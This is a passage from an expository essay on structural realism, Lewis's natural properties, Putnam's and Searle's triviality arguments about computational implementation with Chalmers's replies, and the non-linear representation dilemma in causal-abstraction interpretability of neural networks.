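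Putnam's cherries are a harder case, because the class of actual cherries is probably about as natural as the class of actual cats. But a property in Lewis's sense includes possible things as well as actual ones, and Putnam's cats* are cherries in some possible worlds and cats in others. Defining "cat*" would require defining cats, cherries, mats and trees, and then specifying the cases, so being a cat* is less natural than being a cat.

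### Newman's formula with one more word

If we restrict Newman's formula to natural relations, it becomes:

There is a natural relation R such that the external world has structure W with reference to R.

The relation that arranged the key, cork, spoon and candle in a ring was just a list of pairs. Touching is a more natural relation. The objects in the kitchen drawer might lie in a loop, each touching only its two neighbours, or in a heap, and we would have to open the drawer to find out. Naturalness also counts against Newman's relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", because to define it from physical properties we would first have to explain letters, speakers and naming. But acquaintance also needs a long definition, so it is hard to say how natural a relation has to be.

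Newman had also asked for evidence that the permitted relations don't include one for every structure, and Lewis's account provides some. Suppose that a relation is natural enough if we can define it with at most ten symbols from a vocabulary of twenty. That allows roughly 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, definitions for the more than 10²³ structures on ten objects, so fewer than one in a billion of those structures could belong to a relation that natural. The restricted formula is more informative when W is complicated than when it is simple. If W is a series, many natural relations satisfy the formula, including "heavier than".

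This calculation assumes that we can't freely add names for particular objects. With names for the four people in the ring, we could list the eight pairs far more briefly than we could define acquaintance in terms of particles. Lewis can reply that fundamental physics has no names for people or spoons, so each item on the list needs a physical description. That lengthens the list, but he gives no way to check that it will always be longer than the definition.

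### A brute quality of the world?

Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as an unanalysable feature of things, and Demopoulos and Friedman agree with him against Carnap. Putnam made a similar complaint about Lewis's special classes, calling them "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover special properties, and that someone who thinks all properties are equal can't explain what the physicists are claiming. If every set of things supplied a property, listing properties would be no achievement.

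In *Crash Course on Naturalness*, Sider (2024) argues that the best reason to believe in naturalness is that it solves many problems. One is how to define duplication, or exact likeness. Two electrons can be exactly alike even if only one of them is within five feet of a proton, so exact likeness can't mean having all the same properties. Lewis's definition instead requires duplicates to share their perfectly natural properties, and their parts to match in perfectly natural properties and relations.

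Lewis also used naturalness to explain laws of nature. He held that the laws are the generalisations that belong to the best systems of truths about the world, those that best combine simplicity with information. But we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in the possible worlds where a given system is true, and to nothing in any other world. The sentence "everything is F" then states the whole system, however complicated it was. Since this would make every system equally simple, Lewis allowed only predicates for perfectly natural properties.

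Another of Sider's examples is almost Newman's own construction. Let d be the function that gives the distance between any two points of space, and let f be any bijection from the points to themselves. We can define

d′(x, y) = d(f(x), f(y)).

The new function d′ has all the formal features of a distance function, but it may assign a large distance to neighbouring points. Many people believe that space has real distances, and that d gives them while d′ doesn't. Sider explains the difference by saying that we can define d, at least up to a choice of unit, from the perfectly natural relations among points, such as "x is exactly as far from y as z is from w".

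Someone who thinks that laws and distances are objective therefore has a reason to believe in natural relations that has nothing to do with Newman. It is still unclear what makes a relation natural. Lewis couldn't say that natural properties are those that appear in laws, because he had already defined laws in terms of naturalness. Sider considers defining "natural" as "either charge, mass or distance", if those turn out to be the right ones, but objects mainly that such a list couldn't explain anything. But he also finds it hard to believe that God, after deciding the mass and charge of everything, would still have had to decree which properties are natural. Newman was right that naturalness may have to be a basic feature of the world, but this seems less absurd if the same feature explains likeness, laws and distance.

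### How could anyone know?

Newman's other complaint was that we can't compare relations if we know only which things they hold between. Sider discusses a modern version, in which even an extremely successful theory might use predicates for unnatural properties if naturalness is objective and can't be defined in other terms. Believers in naturalness reply that a theory's success is evidence that its predicates stand for natural properties, just as seeing a table is evidence that there is one. The possibility of error doesn't rule out knowledge in either case.

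This reply is reasonable about reference. If Lewis is right, the villagers' word "cat" refers to cats even if nobody in the village has heard of naturalness. But structural realists need more, because they claim to know that the restricted formula is true. To support that claim, they have to argue from a theory's success to the existence of a natural relation with the structure W, which is a form of the no-miracles argument.

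Degrees of naturalness help with Melia and Saatsi's worry about scientists changing their minds, since being green can remain fairly natural even if it turns out not to be fundamental. Goodman's view is a more serious threat. He thought that green seems more natural than grue only because of facts about us, such as the words we are used to. If he is right, naturalness is no better than Newman's "importance", and it isn't clear how it could apply to relations between events that nobody perceives.

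### More than structure

Demopoulos and Friedman think that anyone who restricts the relations has given up the claim that we know only structure. They must be right, because "natural" fails Tarski's test just as "founded" does. But this concedes less than Newman asked for, which was knowledge of a particular relation such as causal proximity. Someone who accepts the restricted formula can say that four people form a ring under some natural relation without knowing whether it is acquaintance, kinship or debt. Similarly, a structural realist could say that light has a certain structure under some natural relation without knowing which relation it is.

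Bueno and Meier are willing to give up pure structuralism. They quote Steven French and Juha Saatsi, who say that nobody has ever really held a purely structural view of theories. Bueno and Meier keep Carnap's founded relations but treat foundedness as an empirical matter. They illustrate this with a theory of collisions that has a set of particles, two times (before and after the collision), and functions that give each particle's velocity and mass. They argue that the theory isn't trivial, because it requires its objects to be particles and its relations to be ones we can experience.

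The requirement that we can experience the relations excludes arbitrary functions. Saying that the objects are particles doesn't help much, since we can define such functions on particles as easily as on anything else. Bueno and Meier allow three readings of the requirement. A constructive empiricist like van Fraassen can limit it to relations we observe with the naked eye. Other empiricists can add those we observe with instruments that work sufficiently like our senses, and realists can include anything that instruments detect.

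On van Fraassen's reading, the requirement protects only claims about observable things, which Newman's objection never threatened. The realist's reading covers more, but it needs an account of what it is to detect a relation. If an instrument shows only that something moved its needle, we know the relation merely as whatever has that effect. Causation then picks out the relation, which is what "founded" was supposed to do.

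### Did Lewis believe it himself?

Scholars disagree about whether Lewis accepted the theory of reference in *Putnam's Paradox*. Schwarz argued in 2014 that Lewis didn't. Elsewhere Lewis had explained language by conventions, which depend on a community's beliefs and expectations, not by a total theory that our words have to make true. He also wrote in *Putnam's Paradox* that it would be better to start with thought and then turn to language, but that he would discuss the problem on Putnam's terms.

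Janssen-Lauret and MacBride reply that the two theories fit together. Lewis's conventions settle when whole sentences are true, and he had admitted that this leaves the reference of individual words open. They also cite his letters. In 1988 he told the philosopher Peter Forrest, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", meaning that he combined naturalness with fit to a theory. In 2001 he wrote that the content of thought or language can't be fairly determinate without reference magnetism, the usual name for the idea that words tend to refer to natural things.

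Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, answers that Lewis was still discussing Putnam's problem on Putnam's terms. He notes that Lewis later says in the letter to Forrest that the two of them are joining Putnam in ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. He also objects that the theory in *Putnam's Paradox* is supposed to explain when whole sentences are true, so it competes with the account based on conventions. He concedes that one footnote counts against him, because in "Many but Almost One" Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be referents, and cited *Putnam's Paradox* in support. Sider agrees with Schwarz that Lewis used the theory only as a simple illustration.

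The words "my view" in the letter to Forrest are hard to explain away, but so is the fact that the theory gives conventions no role. Both sides accept that Lewis used naturalness to limit what people can believe and desire. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he gave a permutation argument about beliefs and desires instead of words, and again relied on natural properties to exclude the bizarre alternatives.

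## Whether a rock runs every program

A computer program also has a structure, made up of states and rules for moving between them. Philosophers often say that a physical object runs a program when its states can be matched with the program's states. Putnam had helped to found functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's internal states are organised and not on what the system is made of, but he turned against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). In an appendix, he argued that if organisation is a matter of matching states, then an ordinary rock has the organisation of every program, including any that is supposed to be enough for a mind. David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) by adding conditions to the matching one at a time and asking which objects could still meet them.

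### The mapping view

*Computation in Context* (2024) gives the view under attack in a simple form. Let f be a function that assigns a state of the program to each state of the object. The object runs the program if the following holds:

Whenever the object is in a state p with f(p) = m, and the program goes from m to m′, the object goes into a state p′ with f(p′) = m′.

Several physical states may share a label, so f doesn't have to be a bijection. In a desktop computer, for example, many different electrical states count as the same step of a word-processing program.

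Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, calls this kind of view the Standard Position and thinks it has two clear attractions. It gives exact conditions for when an object runs a program, and those conditions don't depend on anyone's beliefs or interests. Cognitive scientists need the second feature because they hope to explain minds by the computations that brains carry out. Their explanation would be circular if a brain carried out a computation only because somebody thought of it as doing so.

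### The four-minute rock

Putnam's programs are finite-state automata, which have a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. The simplest ones take no input, so their starting state determines everything they do.

His argument has two physical premises. According to the Principle of Physical Continuity, electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous except at exceptional points. According to the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, an ordinary object is never in exactly the same complete physical state at two different times. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks in its surroundings keep changing it slightly.

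Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:04. (Putnam used seven minutes, but four are enough.) Let r1 be the set of all the complete states that the rock is in during the first minute, r2 the set for the second minute, and so on. The program alternates between A and B. We call the rock's state A if it belongs to r1 or r3, and B if it belongs to r2 or r4:

| Minute | Set of physical states | Program state |
|---|---|---|
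| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r4 | B |

The rock has gone through A, B, A, B, so by the mapping view it has run the program. Putnam needs the second premise because if the rock returned in the second minute to a state from the first, it would be in A and B at once. Some critics object that his states change with time, but Chalmers thinks they misread the argument. We used the time only to pick out the members of r1, and a rock in one of those states counts as being in A at any time.

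The same four minutes can also be matched to other programs. If a program goes from A to B to C and then stays in C, we label r3 and r4 "C" instead. With two labels there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences of four states, and the rock goes through each of them under some labelling.

Newman's formula left the relation open. Here we know the relation is that one state follows another in time, but we can count any collection of complete physical states as a single state, so the outcome is similar. Saying that the rock went through A, B, A, B under some labelling tells us only that it kept changing.

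John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. As Sprevak explains it, a wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so some pattern in their activity almost certainly has the same structure as the program. Searle didn't identify the pattern, and a smaller object might not contain one. Putnam's argument avoids both problems because he gave a recipe for constructing the mapping, and the recipe also works for small objects.

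Lewis's view of natural properties suggests the objection that "in r1 or r3" is too arbitrary a collection to count as a state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such collections. The distinction would have to be objective if whether something has a mind is an objective matter.

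### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects instead that the rock only happened to go from A to B. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the rock would have warmed up and might have entered a state outside all four sets, which is neither A nor B. He argues that an object runs the program only if it would go from A to B however it came to be in A, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. This condition is counterfactual because it also covers situations that never arose.

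Putnam argued that being in state A caused the rock to go into state B, because someone who knew the rock's state during the first minute and the conditions at its boundary from then on could work out how it would develop. Chalmers replies that this person isn't entitled to know the later boundary conditions. Those conditions include everything that might have disturbed the rock, and the question was whether state A leads to state B without outside influence.

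The rock also fails to implement states that the program doesn't reach on a given run. Suppose the rules are that A and B lead to each other, and that C and D lead to each other. A run that starts in A never gets to C, so Putnam's recipe assigns no physical states to C. The rock obeys the rule for C only in the sense that it never breaks it, and in that sense it obeys any other rule for C too. Chalmers requires that every state of the program have a physical counterpart and that every transition be one the object would make. Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states on a single run.

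Putnam had already dismissed the related demand that the rock would not have gone into B if it had not been in A. Testing this would require deciding which possible situations most resemble the actual one, and he thought resemblance was too vague. Chalmers's condition, like a law of nature, covers all situations in which the object is in A, or perhaps most of them, so it doesn't involve resemblance.

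### A clock and a dial

This looks like a demanding condition, but Chalmers shows that an object can meet it quite cheaply. Suppose the object contains a clock, which is any part that goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, which is a part with many positions that stays wherever someone sets it. We can then label the combinations of clock state and dial position so as to match the four-state program:

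| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the object alternates between A and B. If somebody had set the dial to 2, it would have alternated between C and D. Sunshine doesn't change this, because the clock is reliable and the dial stays where it was set. As long as the clock keeps entering new states, the object would make every transition in the program. Chalmers proves in the same way that an object with a clock and a dial runs every finite-state automaton that takes no input. He thinks most objects have something that could serve as a dial, such as marks on a rock, and that most objects probably contain a clock.

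The counterfactual condition still excludes most programs for an object that has no more states than the program. A rule for ten states gives each state one of ten successors, so there are 10¹⁰ such rules. An object with only ten states, each with its own label, can follow at most 10! = 3,628,800 of these rules under different labellings, or about one in 2,750. The clock and dial avoid this limit because they have many more states than the program.

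Chalmers concludes that automata without input are the wrong programs to consider. Each state has only one successor, so they can only follow a fixed path until it repeats. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person in a lifetime, but it couldn't have done anything else if circumstances had been different.

### Adding inputs and outputs

A program that takes input can go through different sequences of states depending on the input. Putnam accepted that a rock doesn't run every program of this kind, since we can't label inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. He claimed only that any system with the right outputs for its inputs runs the program. If so, functionalism turns into behaviourism, on which having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

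Chalmers illustrates the problem with two programs that behave identically. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other tests whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. We would expect a device built to run the simple program not to run the complicated one as well.

A device with only a clock and a dial can't run the prime-tester, because a clock goes through the same states for every input, while the prime-tester's states depend on which number it has received. But if the device also keeps a list of all its inputs, each possible series of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can work out which state the prime-tester would be in after the same series and label the physical state accordingly. All the counterfactual conditions then hold, provided that a dial supplies any states that no input leads to. Chalmers calls the result "quite counterintuitive"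 but accepts it. Two people who behave alike would then be mentally alike, provided that each carried a video camera to record their inputs and a dial in their pocket.

He also gives an argument that doesn't need cameras. By a theorem of computer science, any two finite-state automata that give the same outputs for the same inputs implement a common, simpler automaton with those same outputs. Suppose that whenever a system runs both a simple program and a more elaborate version of it, and either is enough to produce its behaviour, its mental properties come from the simple one. Then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. A functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism has to reject that supposition or stop describing minds as finite-state automata.

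### Parts that vary separately

Chalmers takes the second approach. The states of a finite-state automaton have no internal parts, whereas a brain has billions of neurons that affect one another. He therefore introduces combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of values, one for each part. The rules determine each part's next value from the parts' current values and any input. A physical system runs such an automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the system would follow the rules for every combination of values. Turing machines and ordinary computer programs can both be described as combinatorial-state automata.

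A small example has two parts, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The next value of x is 1 if exactly one of the two is now 1, and 0 otherwise. The next value of y is the current value of x.

| x and y now | x and y next |
|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If we ignore the parts and treat these as four undivided states, a clock and dial are enough, since three of the states form a cycle and the fourth leads to itself. To represent the parts separately, we might try two clocks in different places. We use the first clock for x and label its successive states 1, 1, 0, repeating. We use the second for y and label its states 0, 1, 1, repeating. If the clocks start together, they go through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and then return to (1, 0), as they should.

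If the second clock had started one step ahead, the pair would begin at (1, 1), and x should then become 0. But the first clock moves to its second state, which we labelled 1. Another labelling wouldn't help. When x is 1, its next value has to be 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is 1. The first clock can't meet both conditions if the second has no effect on it, so we need two parts that interact.

Chalmers thinks this is why few physical systems run any given complex automaton, and why Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't run WordStar. He allows that every system runs some trivial automaton and that a computer can run several programs at once. We can therefore choose among descriptions, but whether each one is correct is still an objective question.

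### Objections to the last step

Chalmers found a counterexample to his own account. It is a system with three parts, each containing a record. At every step, each part replaces its record with a copy of all three records, followed by any new input. Each new record determines the whole previous state of the system, so we can label that record with whatever value the program requires. This works even for combinations of records that never occur. The system at least triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is more than 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No such system could exist for long in our universe. Even if one could, Chalmers doesn't think it would be running the program, so his conditions must leave something out. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or excluding parts that are causally irrelevant, but he doesn't spell out either condition. In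 *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller addresses the closely related question of when two physical states can count as the same computational state.

The requirement of separate regions is essential. Without it, we could go back to the clock and dial and define "x is 1" as all the states we labelled (1, 0) or (1, 1), and "y is 1" as all the states we labelled (1, 1) or (0, 1). The two-part automaton would then be as easy to find as one without parts. Yet the requirement seems too strict, because a computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever there is free space, so one variable may occupy different places at different times. Chalmers proposes either a looser test of independence or a two-stage definition, in which the computer runs a more complicated automaton that tracks where each value is, and this automaton bears a suitable mathematical relation to the original one. He leaves the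 details open.

Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account isn't general enough, leaves important relations unclear and doesn't stop the triviality arguments. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith says his 2009 article on these arguments examines a dilemma for functionalists. Either a functional description of the usual kind applies trivially to any complex system, or it only describes behaviour. A functionalist could respond by requiring physical states that share a label within one machine to be physically alike. Silicon chips and brass wheels could still run the same program, because the requirement doesn't compare one machine with another. But the functionalist would have to say how alike the states must be, and would be relying on something like Lewis's naturalness, which Chalmers hoped to do without.

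Shagrir argues that even if a rock doesn't run every automaton, one system might simultaneously run several that are each supposed to be enough for a mind, and so have several minds. He thinks this undermines the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Chalmers accepts that one system could have several minds. He already expects two minds in a future computer that runs two sufficiently advanced programs, and he proposes that we ascribe a mind to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone.

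Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's claim about whole automata and argues for a weaker one, that over a finite time every system its surroundings can affect reproduces the trace of an automaton's run. The weaker claim still causes trouble if conscious experience depends only on what actually happens. Chalmers mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin that supports this condition. Blocking a connection in a currently idle part of a system changes what the system would have done, but it is hard to believe that this changes what the system is experiencing.

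Functionalists can reply that the idle connections are part of what they meant by organisation. According to the newsletter essay *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, Derek Shiller understands functionalism about consciousness as the view that a system is conscious exactly when it has the right dynamics and is in the right state within them. Dynamics include transitions that never take place. Counting these transitions is plausible for programs, whether or not it is for consciousness. A calculator that shows 12 after someone presses 7 + 5 differs from a recording of the same display, because the calculator would have shown 13 if they had pressed 7 + 6.

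### Replies that don't depend on causes

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, argues that Putnam and Searle overlook computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation takes. To label a rock's states so that they match the moves of a chess program, we first have to work out the moves, so using the rock to play chess saves us no work. But Putnam can answer that the mapping exists whether or not anyone works it out. He could give the same answer to van Fraassen, who asked how we would specify a mapping from a model to the world.

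Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that rocks don't compute because they lack semantic properties (roughly, their states don't stand for anything). This excludes the rock, but then we need to know what makes a state stand for one thing and not another, which was Putnam's question about "cat". Sprevak warns that if the answer depends on what people believe or intend, we can't use computation to explain belief and intention.

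*Computational Implementation* (2016) stops trying to define the physical realisation of a computation and treats it as a primitive concept. Nobody has managed to define causes, persons or knowledge without circularity either, and we can still say illuminating things about them. Sprevak accepts that some concepts have to be basic, but he doesn't want this one counted among the world's basic ingredients, alongside particles and forces. The two positions are compatible, since a concept may resist definition even if particles and forces alone make it apply. Still, calling the concept primitive does little to settle a disagreement about whether the rock runs a program.

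### Three feet north

A mapping can respect every counterfactual and still seem absurd, as a case from the philosophy of physics shows. In quantum mechanics, the wave function of N particles is defined on a space with 3N dimensions, three for each particle. Some philosophers think this space is the fundamental one, so they have to explain why we find ourselves among three-dimensional tables and pointers. *Our Fundamental Physical Space* (Chen 2017) describes their answer as a kind of functionalism about objects. On this view, if we can map the fundamental quantities to others that would behave in all circumstances as we take ordinary objects to behave, then the objects those other quantities describe are real.

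Maudlin and John Hawthorne independently noticed that the functionalist's standard is too easy to satisfy. We can map the location of every object to the point three feet north of it. If there is a table in the kitchen, the mapping gives us another one three feet to the north. If someone had pushed the first table, the second would have moved too, and if the first has four separate legs, so does the second. By that standard, there is a second set of tables and people that nobody has noticed, and another set for every other distance and direction.

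Chen considers three ways out:

- The functionalist can say that space is nothing over and above the relations among objects. The shifted objects have the same spatial relations to one another as the originals, so we have merely described the same world twice. Chen thinks this is the most promising reply, but he objects that functionalism, if true, seems to be true necessarily, whereas this view of space doesn't.
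- The functionalist can require the mapping to be an identity, so that three coordinates in the large space simply are a particle. But the large space was supposed to explain the particles, and Chen argues that explanation of this kind runs in only one direction, while identity runs in both.
- The functionalist can allow only mappings between different spaces. Chen finds this unprincipled, and it doesn't work, because we can map the large space to the ordinary one and then shift the result.

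The physicist and philosopher David Albert tries to use the laws of physics to single out a mapping. The formula for the energy of the particles groups the coordinates in threes, as the formula for distance in ordinary space does, and this is a good reason to group them that way. But the energy formula doesn't rule out the shift, because it depends only on the distances between particles, and those stay the same when everything moves three feet north.

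The shift does less damage to an account of computation. If a laptop runs a program under two different labellings, there is still only one laptop running it. Similarly, Chalmers proposes ascribing minds to pairs, each made up of a system and an automaton, rather than to mappings, so relabelling a brain doesn't create another mind. The absurd result about tables comes from the added assumption that whatever a suitable mapping yields is a further real object.

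### Which causal constraints work

The conditions for running a program exclude progressively more as we add to them:

| What the mapping must respect | What still passes |
|---|---|
| The order of states on the actual run | Anything that keeps changing |
| Also what would follow every other state | Anything with a clock and a dial |
| Also what would follow every input, and the outputs | Anything with the right behaviour, a complete record of its inputs and a dial |
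| Also how separate parts would affect one another | Systems whose parts interact in the right way, and imaginary ones that soon outgrow the universe |

Reliable causation is therefore not enough to stop Putnam's construction, since a clock and a list of inputs are both perfectly reliable. If the causal constraint applies to parts that we must locate separately and can vary separately, the construction fails for any system that could really exist. This requirement partly restricts what counts as a state, because we can no longer build the value of one part out of conditions scattered over the whole system. Someone who accepts every counterfactual condition but allows arbitrary collections of physical states can still find the two-part automaton in a clock and a dial. Anyone who maps a neural network onto an algorithm must likewise decide which combinations of activations may count as a single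 variable.

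## Mapping neural networks onto algorithms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it. Researchers can read and change every activation, but that alone doesn't tell them how the network solves a problem. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to describe the computation as an algorithm people can follow.

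Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a causal standard for when such a description is faithful. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's internal variables and making the corresponding change in the network's activations produce matching outputs. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any algorithm that gives the right answers can meet this standard if nothing limits which change in the activations counts as the corresponding one.

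### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network is given four coloured squares, a left pair and a right pair. It has to output yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. One algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair matches and stores the result as L, then does the same for the right pair and stores the result as R. It outputs yes if L and R are equal.

To test whether the network works this way, we choose two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be red, red, blue, blue, so that L and R are both true and the answer is yes. Let the source be red, green, blue, blue, so that L is false. In an interchange intervention, we run the algorithm on the base but give L the value it has on the source. L is now false and R is still true, so the answer changes to no. We then run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly represent L.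 Finally, we run the network on the base, replace the same activations with the recorded ones, and see whether it also answers no.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a high score means the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm.

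An alignment map specifies which activations represent which variables. In the simplest case, each variable has its own neurons. But a variable may be spread over many neurons that also help to represent other things, so Geiger and colleagues allow us to translate the activations into new coordinates before swapping anything, as long as the translation is reversible. (Sutter and colleagues use "alignment map" for this translation alone.)

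Suppose that a layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 1 for the base and 0 and 2 for the source, and that L corresponds to their sum. The base has sum 4 and difference 2, and the source has sum 2 and difference −2. If we replace the base's sum with the source's and keep the base's difference, we get sum 2 and difference 2, which correspond to activations of 2 and 0. The network then continues its computation from these activations.

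Adding and subtracting is a linear translation. Researchers often use only linear translations, usually rotations, and find a suitable one by distributed alignment search. They leave the network unchanged and train the translation until the network's outputs after interventions agree with the algorithm's. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be linear.

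### A map for any algorithm

If we allow every reversible translation, then by Sutter and colleagues' theorem any algorithm for a task describes any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, and of digital images of a given size.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. The paper includes a proof that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when their weights are still random and we ignore rounding.
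- In every layer, for each possible output, there are some activations from which the network would give that output without a tie. No input has to produce those activations.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

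The last condition limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem also covers only interventions that insert values some input would produce, possibly after earlier interventions, but those are the ones researchers use in practice.

A toy network illustrates the construction. It takes the positions of two switches as input and outputs whether they are the same or different. It has one hidden layer of two neurons. The four inputs produce four distinct activation patterns in that layer: pattern 1 for up and up, 2 for up and down, 3 for down and up, and 4 for down and down.

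We want to match this network with two different algorithms. Algorithm A stores the position of the first switch as V, then compares V with the position of the second switch. Algorithm B works out in one step whether the two switches are in the same position, stores the result as V, and reports V.

We translate pattern 1 into the coordinates (1, 1), pattern 2 into (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate represents V and the second is spare. Either coordinate is enough to identify the input, so we can work out V from the first one, whichever algorithm we choose.

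An interchange intervention replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's. If the base is pattern 1 and the source is pattern 4, the result is (4, 1). None of the four patterns has these coordinates, so we are free to decide which activations they translate back into. According to the first algorithm, V is now "down" and the second switch is up, so the answer should be "different". We therefore choose activations from which the network reports "different". According to the second algorithm, V is now "same", so we choose activations from which it reports "same". With pattern 1 as the base, the requirements are:

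| Source | Coordinates after the swap | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (up, down) | (2, 1) | same | different |
| 3 (down, up) | (3, 1) | different | different |
| 4 (down, down) | (4, 1) | different | same |

The same method works for all 4 × 3 = 12 mixed pairs of coordinates. The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist. A small enough change to these activations doesn't affect the output, so there are infinitely many to choose from and we never have to reuse any. The translation is therefore reversible, and both algorithms get a perfect score on the same network. For networks with more layers, the proof repeats this step at each layer and uses the spare coordinates to keep track of earlier variables.

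The network contributes very little to this result, because we wrote the right answers for the 12 mixed pairs into the map. The network only had to be able to output both "same" and "different". Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is a form of extreme overfitting: it fits the known cases without capturing any general pattern. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the map by training on a limited number of examples.

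### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of maps to see whether such maps can be learned. Identity maps assign variables directly to neurons, linear maps first apply a rotation or reflection, and non-linear maps use a reversible neural network of adjustable size.

The first experiment used the task with the two pairs, with lists of four numbers in place of coloured squares. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the score of the algorithm with L and R dropped substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. The score was almost perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear, so the drop does not establish that the network no longer represents L and R separately by the third layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even when the network was untrained and had random weights.

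One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item and does the rest of the work in one step, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The second condition still seemed to hold, since no two of 1,280,000 sampled inputs had the same activations. When trained on that many examples, the non-linear map couldn't get above 55% even on those examples, but when trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them. Sutter and colleagues concluded that the map was probably too small to fit the complicated function that the theorem requires.

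The second task was indirect object identification by language models. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm scored 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

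They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to get the answers right only after about 3,000 steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. The researchers checked five more versions of this model, trained from different random starting points, and failed to find a good non-linear map for one of them.

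A model that can't do the task can still score 100% because the score counts runs with an intervention. Without an intervention, translating the activations and then translating them back changes nothing, so the model gives its usual wrong answer. After an intervention, the coordinates are a mixture, which the map can turn into activations that produce the right name. Checking the model's ordinary answers as well would therefore expose a random network, but not a wrong algorithm in a network that does the task.

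In a third experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested that case on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. Let A, B and C each be true when a certain pair of items matches. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to store "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer, and another to store B and "A or C". With linear maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference nearly disappeared in the first network and disappeared entirely in the second.

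This is better evidence than the random networks provide, because both algorithms give the right answers and we know which one the researchers trained each network to use. It gives less support to linear maps, since the training placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map could easily recover it.

### Why not insist on linear maps?

Restricting ourselves to linear maps blocks the construction. A linear translation of two coordinates is fully determined by what it does to two independent patterns, so we could no longer choose separate results for the 12 mixed pairs. But the restriction is justified only if networks represent variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues list evidence that they don't always do so. Other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and that some recurrent networks store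 sequences non-linearly. (The circle is a mild exception, since a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains it.)

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but if we allow any map, a high score is almost uninformative. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the variable is linearly encoded, and otherwise looking for a compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

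*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) contains an example of the first problem. The researchers looked for the digit a language model carries from one column to the next in four-digit arithmetic. They learned a rotation for each of two versions of the model, then tested whether swapping the relevant coordinates changed the answer as a different carry would. On 64 new pairs of problems, it did so once (1.6%) for one version and eight times (12.5%) for the other. We can't tell from these scores whether the models don't use a carry, whether they encode it non-linearly, or whether the search missed a rotation that works.

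Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that imitate the variable in the proposed algorithm by linking causally unrelated parts of a network. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but combining them with other linear maps made spurious pathways more likely. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided researchers check for such pathways.

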